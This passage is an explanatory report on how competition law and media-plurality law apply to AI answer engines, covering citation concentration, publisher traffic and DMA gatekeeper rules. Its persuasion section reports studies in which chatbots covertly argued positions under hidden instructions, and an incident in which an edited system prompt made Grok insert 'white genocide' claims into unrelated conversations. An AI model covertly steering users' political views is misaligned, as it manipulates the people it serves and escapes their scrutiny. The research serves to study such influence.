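# Competition Law and Media-Plurality Law Applied to AI Answer Engines

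## How answer engines select information, and what the two bodies of law protect

An AI answer engine is a service that answers questions in composed text, often after searching the web. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Google's search engine also has two such features. AI Overviews shows a generated summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a separate conversational page. Google reported in its June 2026 announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion.

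Whoever runs a service of that size influences which outlets and claims a large part of the public sees. Two bodies of law might limit this power. Competition law deals with power over a market, and media-plurality law deals with power over public opinion. Both predate answer engines, and how well either fits depends on how the engines turn a question into an answer.

### One question, step by step

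On 6 October 2026 Paramount Skydance acquired its competitor Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, putting CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher (2026) notes in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* that twelve state attorneys general had challenged the deal. Suppose that the next morning a reader asks an answer engine why critics object to the merger.

A phone's maker influences which search service or assistant people use by choosing the one that opens first. The European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, found in its case over Google's Android software that people rarely change such defaults. The law firm Hausfeld's comment *Landmark EU General Court Google Android decision signals tougher antitrust enforcement* describes the result as a distribution advantage that rivals could not make up through other channels.

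If the question reaches Google, the company's systems determine whether to compose an answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews appear where the company has high confidence in the response, and may not appear for breaking news. Google does not publish the criteria, so outsiders have to infer them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions but 7.5% for searches about politics. The merger question is a "why" question on a political subject, so an overview may or may not appear.

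Once the system sets out to answer, the model interprets the question rather than passing on the words as typed. Google tells website owners that its model generates a batch of related queries and runs them together, a technique it calls query fan-out. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT rewrites the question into targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower ones. ChatGPT may also draw on saved memories, so if it has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan ones there. In the merger case, a query about antitrust objections and a query about CNN's editorial independence would bring back different pages, and the reader may never learn which one the model sent. The developer controls this step by how it trains and instructs the model.

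The queries then go to a web index, a searchable store of pages. Google has its own. OpenAI sometimes sends queries to outside search providers, and its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a provider for business and university customers. The company that writes an answer may therefore depend on another company to find information. Few firms could avoid this dependence by building their own index. In its investigation of Google's search business, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025) reported widespread concern that Google's index of billions of websites and its record of trillions of past searches would be extremely hard for others to replicate.

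Publishers also have some control, because they can block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, or forbid particular uses of what the crawlers gather. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and a version of Gemini in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that the other two retrieved regularly. All 21, including CNN, had blocked Google-Extended, the setting a site uses to withhold its content from Gemini. A reader who asked that version of Gemini the merger question would probably have received no link to CNN, one of the two newsrooms at stake.

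The system chooses which of the pages it retrieves to use. Google describes this choice as rooted in its ordinary ranking, but the two selections differ considerably. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages and found that, on average, only 18% of the combined sources appeared in both lists. In a smaller sample from the same study, the ordinary results of Google and Bing resembled each other even less, so low overlap does not prove distortion. The display matters more to the reader, because an AI Overview shows three sources and requires another click to see the rest.

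Composition has no real counterpart in a page of links. The model condenses its sources into a few paragraphs, which determines what comes first, what is left out and what counts as the answer. The study by Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. On these questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. Google wrote that it had designed AI Mode to avoid taking positions on disputed topics, but conceded that answers may mirror the web where most of the available material leans one way. The text also does not always match its sources. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. They could not find most of these unsupported claims anywhere in the cited pages, though paywalls may explain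 a few cases.

The citations come last. OpenAI says only that responses using web search "may include" them, and Google has been training AI Mode's models to determine when and how to link.

Ten ranked links also reflect one company's choices, but Xu and colleagues note that while Google used to choose what to surface, users chose what to read and whom to trust. A search about the merger would show ten headlines, each labeled with its outlet, and the reader could compare CNN's account with a competitor's. An answer engine gives its own account and cites the outlets as support. Its sources are also less stable. When Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches twice, the sources in AI Overviews changed more between runs than the ordinary results did, so two readers with the same question may get answers based on different reporting.

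### What competition law protects

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule on the conduct of a single powerful firm, prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, explain how the Commission interprets the rule in light of the case law. The aim is effective competition, which the Commission expects to bring consumers better prices, quality, choice and innovation. Article 102 allows a firm to become dominant by being better than its rivals, but gives a dominant firm a special responsibility not to distort the competition that remains.

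Dominance is economic strength that allows a firm to prevent effective competition and to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. American law calls a comparable position monopoly power. A market share of 50% or more, held for a sustained period, is evidence of dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40% but does not rule it out.

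Any such percentage depends on how the market is defined, which means identifying the products that put effective and immediate competitive pressure on the firm. For answer engines, this may well be the hardest part of a case. If ChatGPT and Google Search compete for the same questions, Google's share is smaller than if conventional search is a market of its own. The CMA has had to make a decision of this kind. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode in its designation of Google's search business but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep the matter under review. Price is little help in defining the market, since most people pay nothing to search. In markets without prices, the European Commission accepts the number of users or the intensity of use as better measures. It also warns that high shares in a young, fast-growing market may not last, so an answer engine could lead its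 field for a year or two without being dominant.

A dominant firm commits an abuse when it harms competition or exploits those who depend on it, without objective justification. Exclusionary abuse shuts out rivals by methods that depart from normal competition. For example, a dominant search company might commit this type of abuse by using its contracts with phone makers to keep rival assistants off their devices. Exploitative abuse harms trading partners or consumers directly, for example through unfair terms. Publishers might bring a complaint of this second type.

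None of this depends on whether the answer about the merger was balanced. The General Court, the EU's lower court, came closest to the subject in its 2022 judgment on Android. It held that Google's practices had harmed consumers' interest in having more than one source of information on the internet, and that this interest was necessary for plurality in a democratic society. The Commission quotes the point in a footnote to its Guidelines. One could go further and argue that a wide choice of sources is part of a search product's quality, which the Guidelines define broadly. Loss of plurality would be the harm, but an enforcer would still have to show both dominance and abusive conduct.

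### What plurality law protects

Media plurality means that no single owner or voice has too much influence over public opinion and that people can reach a range of views. External plurality is diversity across separately owned outlets, while internal plurality is diversity of views within one outlet or service. The Paramount deal raises a concern about external plurality because CBS News and CNN, which had different owners, now have the same one. Internal plurality might not suffer if they continued to broadcast as wide a range of opinion as before.

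Both ideas carry over to answer engines, but imperfectly. External plurality could refer to the number of separately owned engines, or to the number of separately owned outlets that those engines cite. Internal plurality would concern the range of views within one engine's answers. Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that generative AI is the next media intermediary after search engines and social media, and that it continues a shift from many mostly local media organisations to three or four global corporations. On this view, a service that shapes what people know about public affairs raises the concerns of media regulation because of its function, whether or not it employs journalists.

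A firm can comply with one body of law while undermining the aims of the other. An answer engine that wins 80% of users because they like it, charges them nothing and treats its rivals fairly is dominant but does not breach Article 102. If it also takes most of its political reporting from two newspapers, those newspapers and the engine's developer gain an influence over opinion that plurality law exists to prevent. Conversely, a dominant search company might demote competing shopping sites in its results while drawing its answers on politics from dozens of outlets across the political spectrum. That company may well be fined for abuse, but a plurality regulator would have little reason to intervene.

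### Acting after the harm or before it

The two bodies of law also differ in when they take effect, and so do the rules within competition law. Authorities enforce Article 102 after the conduct has occurred, and must investigate, define the market, establish dominance and prove abuse before ordering a change. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation in force since November 2022, sets fixed duties in advance for large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that these duties apply regardless of the actual or presumed effects of the gatekeeper's conduct, and can bind a firm that is not dominant.

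Regulators have responded to publishers' complaints about AI Overviews both by investigating existing conduct and by imposing duties in advance. On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. In the UK, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. Before that, a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search. Google began testing a separate setting in the UK in June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026), a trade news item, reports that Google extended the setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August.

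The British route is slower than it looks because it began in January 2025, when the CMA opened the investigation that led to Google's designation. Duties set in advance also have to anticipate the product. Hausfeld reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, thought parts of the Google case "could have worked" under the DMA but found the older rules "much more effective". Article 102 has no closed list of services or practices, which is a considerable advantage when a service did not exist when the rules were drafted.

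### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities and students of media ownership share one measuring tool, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one firm's share in percent and n is the number of firms. The index ranges from near 0, when many small firms divide the market, to 10,000, when one firm holds all of it. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

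The table uses invented figures for a country with four news outlets. It compares each outlet's share of readers' visits with its share of an answer engine's citations.

| Outlet | Share of traffic (%) | Squared | Share of citations (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 60 | 3,600 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 25 | 625 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| **HHI** | | **3,000** | | **4,350** |
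| **Equal-sized outlets** | | **3.3** | | **2.3** |

If readers' attention followed the citations, this country would lose the equivalent of one outlet out of three, although all four would still be publishing under the same owners. A merger of outlets B and C would raise the traffic index by less, from 3,000 to 4,200, but it would attract scrutiny. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, the authorities presume a merger between competitors illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by enough (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A change in how an engine picks its sources triggers no such review because it involves no merger.

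The index has limits that matter more for plurality than for competition. It counts owners or outlets but does not measure what they publish. It also depends heavily on who is counted. Carragher found that the American figure fell by a factor of four when large platforms were removed from a list of news sites. The index also leaves out the engine itself. If one company writes every answer, the index for the writers of answers is 10,000, however evenly the citations are divided among the four outlets.

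AI citations can look more or less concentrated depending on what they are compared with. Carragher found that the citations of major AI systems were more concentrated than the traffic of news outlets, while Xu and colleagues found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated than the links on Google's first page. Both findings can be true because Carragher counted only news outlets and Xu and colleagues counted websites of every kind.

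## Evidence on sources, readers and opinion

### Which news outlets AI systems cite

To compare AI citations with news traffic, Carragher and Kathleen Carley, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, first had to identify each outlet's owner, because no public dataset recorded this across countries. They took the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, and estimates of monthly visits from SimilarWeb, a web-traffic company. This gave them concentration figures for 77 countries, compared with 30 in the largest earlier study. In the 42 countries with the fullest records, the median news market is about as concentrated as one with six owners of equal size. Across 55 countries, journalists tended to report more pressure from owners where the largest owner had a bigger share of the traffic.

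The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data. Ahrefs takes questions from Google's "People Also Ask" feature and counts the sites that five AI systems cite in response. For each country and system, Carragher calculated the HHI of the same outlets using shares of visits and again using shares of citations. The table gives the median across countries of the citation HHI divided by the visit HHI. A ratio above 1 means that the system's citations are more concentrated than readers' visits. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant, and Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

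| System | Citation HHI ÷ traffic HHI, by outlet | Countries where citations are more concentrated | Same ratio, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 |
| AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 |

In a market with six equal owners, the owner-level ratio for AI Overviews would leave the equivalent of about four and a half equal owners. The ratios tend to be higher in countries where ownership is dispersed, so plurality may fall most in the markets with the most owners.

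The systems also resemble each other more than the popularity of the outlets would explain. Carragher ranked each country's outlets by traffic and by each system's citations, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation between a system's ranking and the traffic ranking was 0.51, and the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. If two systems' rankings each correlated with traffic at 0.51 but the systems otherwise chose independently, their rankings would correlate with each other at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. The actual median correlation between systems was 0.65. Something besides popularity leads different companies' systems to cite the same outlets, but it can't be identified from these data.

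How often AI systems cite state media depends partly on the language of the question. Carragher used Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions to AI systems, about 40% of them not in English. When users asked in their country's own language, the systems cited its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. The systems cited state media almost exactly in proportion to their traffic, while the comparable commercial outlets got only 0.61 times their share. Russia and China account for well over half of the 2,961 citations and for most of the effect. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and for Chinese state media and Mandarin the figure was 2.5. A test that gave each of ten countries equal weight found no significant departure from traffic shares, and neither did the mostly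 English data from Ahrefs in most cases. The result is a reason to audit these systems in Russian and Mandarin, but it is weak evidence about state media in general.

Carragher also estimated how such citation habits could affect a whole market. If every visit that now comes from ordinary search results came through AI Overviews instead, and those visits were divided among outlets in proportion to the overviews' citations, the concentration index would rise by 33.3% in the US and by 26.3% in the median country. The US increase is about 3.4 times the 9.9% increase from putting the outlets of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery under one owner.

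This is an extreme case, not a forecast. It assumes that overviews handle all searches and that traffic follows citations, and Carragher concedes that only data collected over time could establish whether traffic does so. The citation counts are a snapshot from a commercial panel whose questions are proprietary and lean towards English and the United States. Ownership records exist for only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that the systems cited. The comparison itself is also a problem, because an answer has room for only a few links and will tend to omit small outlets that still collect some visits. Some extra concentration may therefore be unavoidable in any system of this kind. Search Arena produced similar ratios but with wide margins of error. Carragher presents the AI findings as hypotheses for later work to test.

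### The sources beyond news

News makes up a small part of what these systems cite. According to Business Today's *Users are clicking less when Google shows AI Overviews on search* (2025), news sites accounted for 5% of the links in AI Overviews, the same as in standard results. Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources. Carragher's ratios therefore describe how the systems divide a small share of their citations, and the other sources may have more influence on how a reader understands a public question.

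Across all kinds of websites, AI answers cite the most popular ones less often than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues audited the first source that Google's products gave for each question. It came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of questions in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. In the AI products, the first source was more often one of Google's own sites, especially YouTube, and less often a government or educational institution. Figures in Business Today show the opposite for government sites, which made up 6% of the links in overviews and 2% in standard results. The result from Grossman and colleagues is probably the better guide, because they compared the products question by question and so it does not depend on the mix of subjects.

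Smaller sites are not necessarily worse, but the audit found that overviews sometimes relied on poor sources. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim. To test political information, the researchers asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Overviews appeared for 93.8% of these questions. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate for political searches, but they used trending topics, which seldom produce an overview. The credibility of sources differed little between Google's ordinary results and its overviews. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, gave a medium or low rating to 10.6% of the sources in ordinary results and 11.4% of those in overviews.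 The share was 15.0% for Gemini, which also relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. The ratings cover only about half of the sources.

Small changes in the wording of a query affect which sources appear in AI Overviews. When Grossman and colleagues made edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the source lists for the two wordings were 29% less similar than those for two identical searches. The drop for ordinary search results was 14%. Overviews with less similar sources also had less similar text. Auditors therefore have to ask each question several times and in several wordings.

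Some of the pages that answer engines cite are written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. A program that detects machine-written text flagged about 16% of the cited pages. Detectors make mistakes, and machine-written pages can be accurate, but a publisher that wants to influence answers can now produce citable pages very cheaply. The study also found that the engines cited a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and a very large number of others only once or twice.

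### What happens to publishers' traffic

Publishers earn money when people visit their sites, so a citation earns them nothing unless readers follow it. Comparing traffic before and after Google introduced AI Overviews cannot isolate their effect, because other things changed at the same time. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that avoided this problem. The 1,065 participants, who were in the United States and used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February.

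The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374 participants, it removed every AI Overview before the page appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. A further 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Google showed or would have shown an overview for about 42% of searches. On these, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who did not see it, a reduction of 38%. With the overview, 72% of searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups behaved alike. The number of searches did not change, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. In a later summary of their revised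 results, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%.

These percentages apply only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the first draft's figures imply a loss of about 15% of outbound clicks, a share that will grow if Google shows overviews more often. Position also seems to matter, since almost the whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where over 80% of them appeared. Clicks were the same with or without an overview lower down. But Google decides where each overview appears, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of question asked.

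Google has maintained that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this: visitors stayed about as long and left as quickly whether or not they had seen an overview. Participants without overviews were also just as satisfied with their searches. In the AI Mode group, many people left the study or installed other extensions to avoid the new page. Those who stayed clicked on publishers' links far less often than people with ordinary search, but they were no longer a random sample.

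Citations inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, and the ordinary results seem to direct most of the traffic that websites still receive. If people seldom click on citations, a cited newspaper may shape an answer that a million people read and still gain almost no visitors. Carragher's scenario may therefore describe whose reporting readers absorb better than it describes whose websites they visit.

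The experiment provides little evidence about news in particular, because it counted clicks to websites of every kind. It also covered only two weeks of browsing by desktop users who take paid surveys. Longer studies would be needed to show whether lost visits will close newsrooms or reduce their reporting. Agarwal and Sen add that their results do not establish an antitrust violation, since they did not define a market or examine exclusionary conduct.

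### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre in Oxford, runs the main international survey of news habits. Its *Digital News Report 2026* covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford's summary, 10% of them used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The report describes this as "fast rather than explosive growth", as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

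The average hides large differences between age groups and countries. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 16% of people under 35 use chatbots for news, and that use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not increase in the US, the UK, France or Germany. The UK had the lowest figure of any market, at 4%. Use has thus stopped growing, at least for now, in the US, the UK and Germany, three of the four jurisdictions whose laws matter most here. Chatbots also remain well behind older platforms. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts the use of YouTube alone for news at 24%.

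The Online Citizen reports that 38% of people who use chatbots for news belong to the survey's group of "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. Such people probably have other sources to check an answer against. However, The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original.

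The 10% figure is an incomplete measure of the power of answer engines. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) looks at standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which people have to choose to open. AI Overviews, which have billions of users, appear whether or not the reader wants them. General use of AI is also growing faster than its use for news. Across six markets, the share of people using a generative AI tool each week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Among the assistants, ChatGPT has the clearest claim to be a rival search service. Industry estimates that Grossman and colleagues cite put its daily search queries above those of Bing, the second most popular search engine.

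### Whether AI conversations change political views

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants state their opinion, talk with a model instructed to change it, and state their opinion again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of the time moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a short persuasive message that the same model had written.

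A month later, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect.

The models persuaded people much as an answer engine answers questions, by supplying facts and evidence. Telling a model to do this raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and instructions that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The more persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. Smaller models could be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download, had it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

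Attitudes to candidates appear harder to shift than attitudes to issues. In a *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the British one, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Checking the accuracy of each sentence in an answer would not detect such omissions.

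These numbers measure the effect of a political conversation with an AI, but not how often people would choose to have one outside a study. The participants had agreed to discuss politics, and in the *Nature* study they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test covert persuasion. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it as an everyday assistant for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally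 into the conversation. The other participants used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, after which some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a ballot question, these shifts would be equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

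Velez and colleagues chose a subject with links to work, money and the economy for the hidden campaign and expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never saw a mention. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Limited exposure does not fully explain the gap in persuasion, however. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it few, and were no more persuaded. Timing may account for some of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of most hidden messages had days or weeks to fade.

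Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much influence, which would make the persuasion easier to detect and might drive customers away.

That conclusion is less reassuring for answer engines than for chatbots in general. The hidden campaign had to introduce its subject into conversations about other things, whereas people ask an answer engine about the subject directly. In a test closer to this situation, the same study paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to weigh its good and bad sides. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an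 effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted answer to a question somebody has asked can have a moderate and fairly durable effect. The study did not test biased sources, which Velez and colleagues think could have a larger effect than the instructions they used.

How much this matters depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Elections and voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. People who raise politics with a chatbot tend to have firm views already, though a shift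 of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

### When operators change the answers

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatment. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A developer places these instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation, so one edit changes the answers for all users at once. This edit failed as persuasion because it was conspicuous. A change that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

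On X, the social network under the same control as xAI, users can press a button to have Grok explain another person's post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined how this feature handled posts about abortion. They gave Grok 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, along with the instructions that X has published for the feature. They repeated this five times per post and had another AI model classify the 1,170 claims that Grok produced.

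For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. The tilt was no longer statistically significant when they removed the guideline that Grok should give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions). Removing any one of the other three did not significantly reduce the tilt.

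This finding ties a political tilt to a specific sentence that a company wrote, which is rare. It does not prove that X meant to favour one side on abortion, a subject the guideline never mentions. The test covered only one issue and 78 posts, and ran outside the live service. Tilts can also arise without such a sentence. When the same researchers told nine language models to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning, the models still nudged the text, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

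Readers' beliefs were not measured after either Grok episode. The experiments did measure changes in belief, but they used instructions that researchers had written. To prove steering at scale, a study would have to trace the effect of an operator's own change on its users' views, and none of these studies does so. Small average effects would make this difficult even for a regulator with full access to a company's records, because news events and campaigns move opinion at the same time.

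Small effects could also add up as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system edits what people write. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, people combine their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions that their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. The AI keeps a proportion m of each expressed opinion and replaces the remainder with a position of its own, ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and nobody has more influence than anyone else, the average opinion eventually shifts by

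shift = B × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)], with B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average original opinion, and B is the change the AI makes in one round of editing. Suppose the average is 0.4, the AI's position is 0.7, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3. One round of editing moves the average by 0.03. The long-run shift is 0.057, nearly twice as much, because people keep responding to opinions the AI has already moved. In simulations on real networks, with a language model's actual edits, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-round effect.

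The multiplication occurs in a model, and nobody has observed it among real users. The model is also of a tool that edits messages between people. An answer engine gives its text to one reader at a time, so its influence would spread only if readers repeated what they read.

A slant has to appear in a system's answers, so outside auditors can look for this kind of influence by asking the same questions every week and checking for changes. Finding the cause is harder. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the tilt to one guideline because X had published its instructions. If a company keeps its instructions private, an auditor might see the answers change but could not tell whether someone had rewritten the prompt, retrained the model or altered the choice of sources.

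## Which AI services count as gatekeepers

The DMA's duties apply to a particular service only once the European Commission has put it on a list. Google Search has been on the list since September 2023, but ChatGPT, which answers many of the same questions, is not on it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month the DMA entered into force, so the lawmakers who wrote the law's service categories could not have had it in mind.

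### How the Commission designates a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten types of core platform service: online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not on the list, and a company that offers none of the listed services cannot become a gatekeeper, however large it grows. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, counts seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services.

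A gatekeeper must meet three requirements. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must run a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users. And its position must be entrenched and durable, or foreseeably become so in the near future.

Enforcers could argue for years about whether a company fits these descriptions, so the DMA presumes that it does if it meets certain numerical thresholds. A company has a significant impact if it offers the service in at least three member states and either its EU turnover reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or its average market value reached €75 billion in the last one. The service is an important gateway if it had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year. The company's position is entrenched if the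 service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

Companies check these figures themselves and must notify the Commission within two months of meeting all of them. The Commission then has 45 working days after receiving complete information to designate the company as a gatekeeper. Once designated, the company has six months to comply with the duties.

A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that its service is an exception. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the review, records 15 of these rebuttals. The European Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five. Google's parent company, Alphabet, avoided designation for Gmail because email runs on open standards and the Commission did not consider Gmail an important gateway for businesses. Microsoft's Bing also met the thresholds, but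 the Commission decided in February 2024, after an investigation, not to designate it. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its designation, lost in the General Court in 2024 and has appealed. The court confirmed that the company bears the burden of proof.

The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, on qualitative grounds, after a market investigation. It can consider the company's size, its data, the number of businesses and people that use the service, how hard it is for them to switch, and whether the company can use its position in one market to gain an advantage in another. The Commission designated Apple this way in April 2024 for iPadOS, its tablet operating system.

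The most recent designations also came this way. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest cloud services, were important gateways even though neither met the thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Kitson (2026) reported the final decision on 8 December in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*. The companies have six months to comply, so their duties will begin almost nineteen months after the Commission opened its investigations in November 2025.

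The cloud cases test how broadly the qualitative route can apply. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, argues that the Commission confused being large with being a gatekeeper. ICLE accepts that cloud services are eligible but insists that the Commission must prove every statutory condition separately. An AI company would probably make the same argument, and it would have a point if the Commission relied mainly on user numbers.

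The Commission can impose a limited set of duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. This option seems well suited to a fast-growing AI assistant, but the Commission had not used it for any company by April 2026.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DMA could cover a standalone assistant under either of two existing categories. The choice of category affects which part of the product the duties apply to and which businesses count as depending on it.

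| | Online search engine | Virtual assistant |
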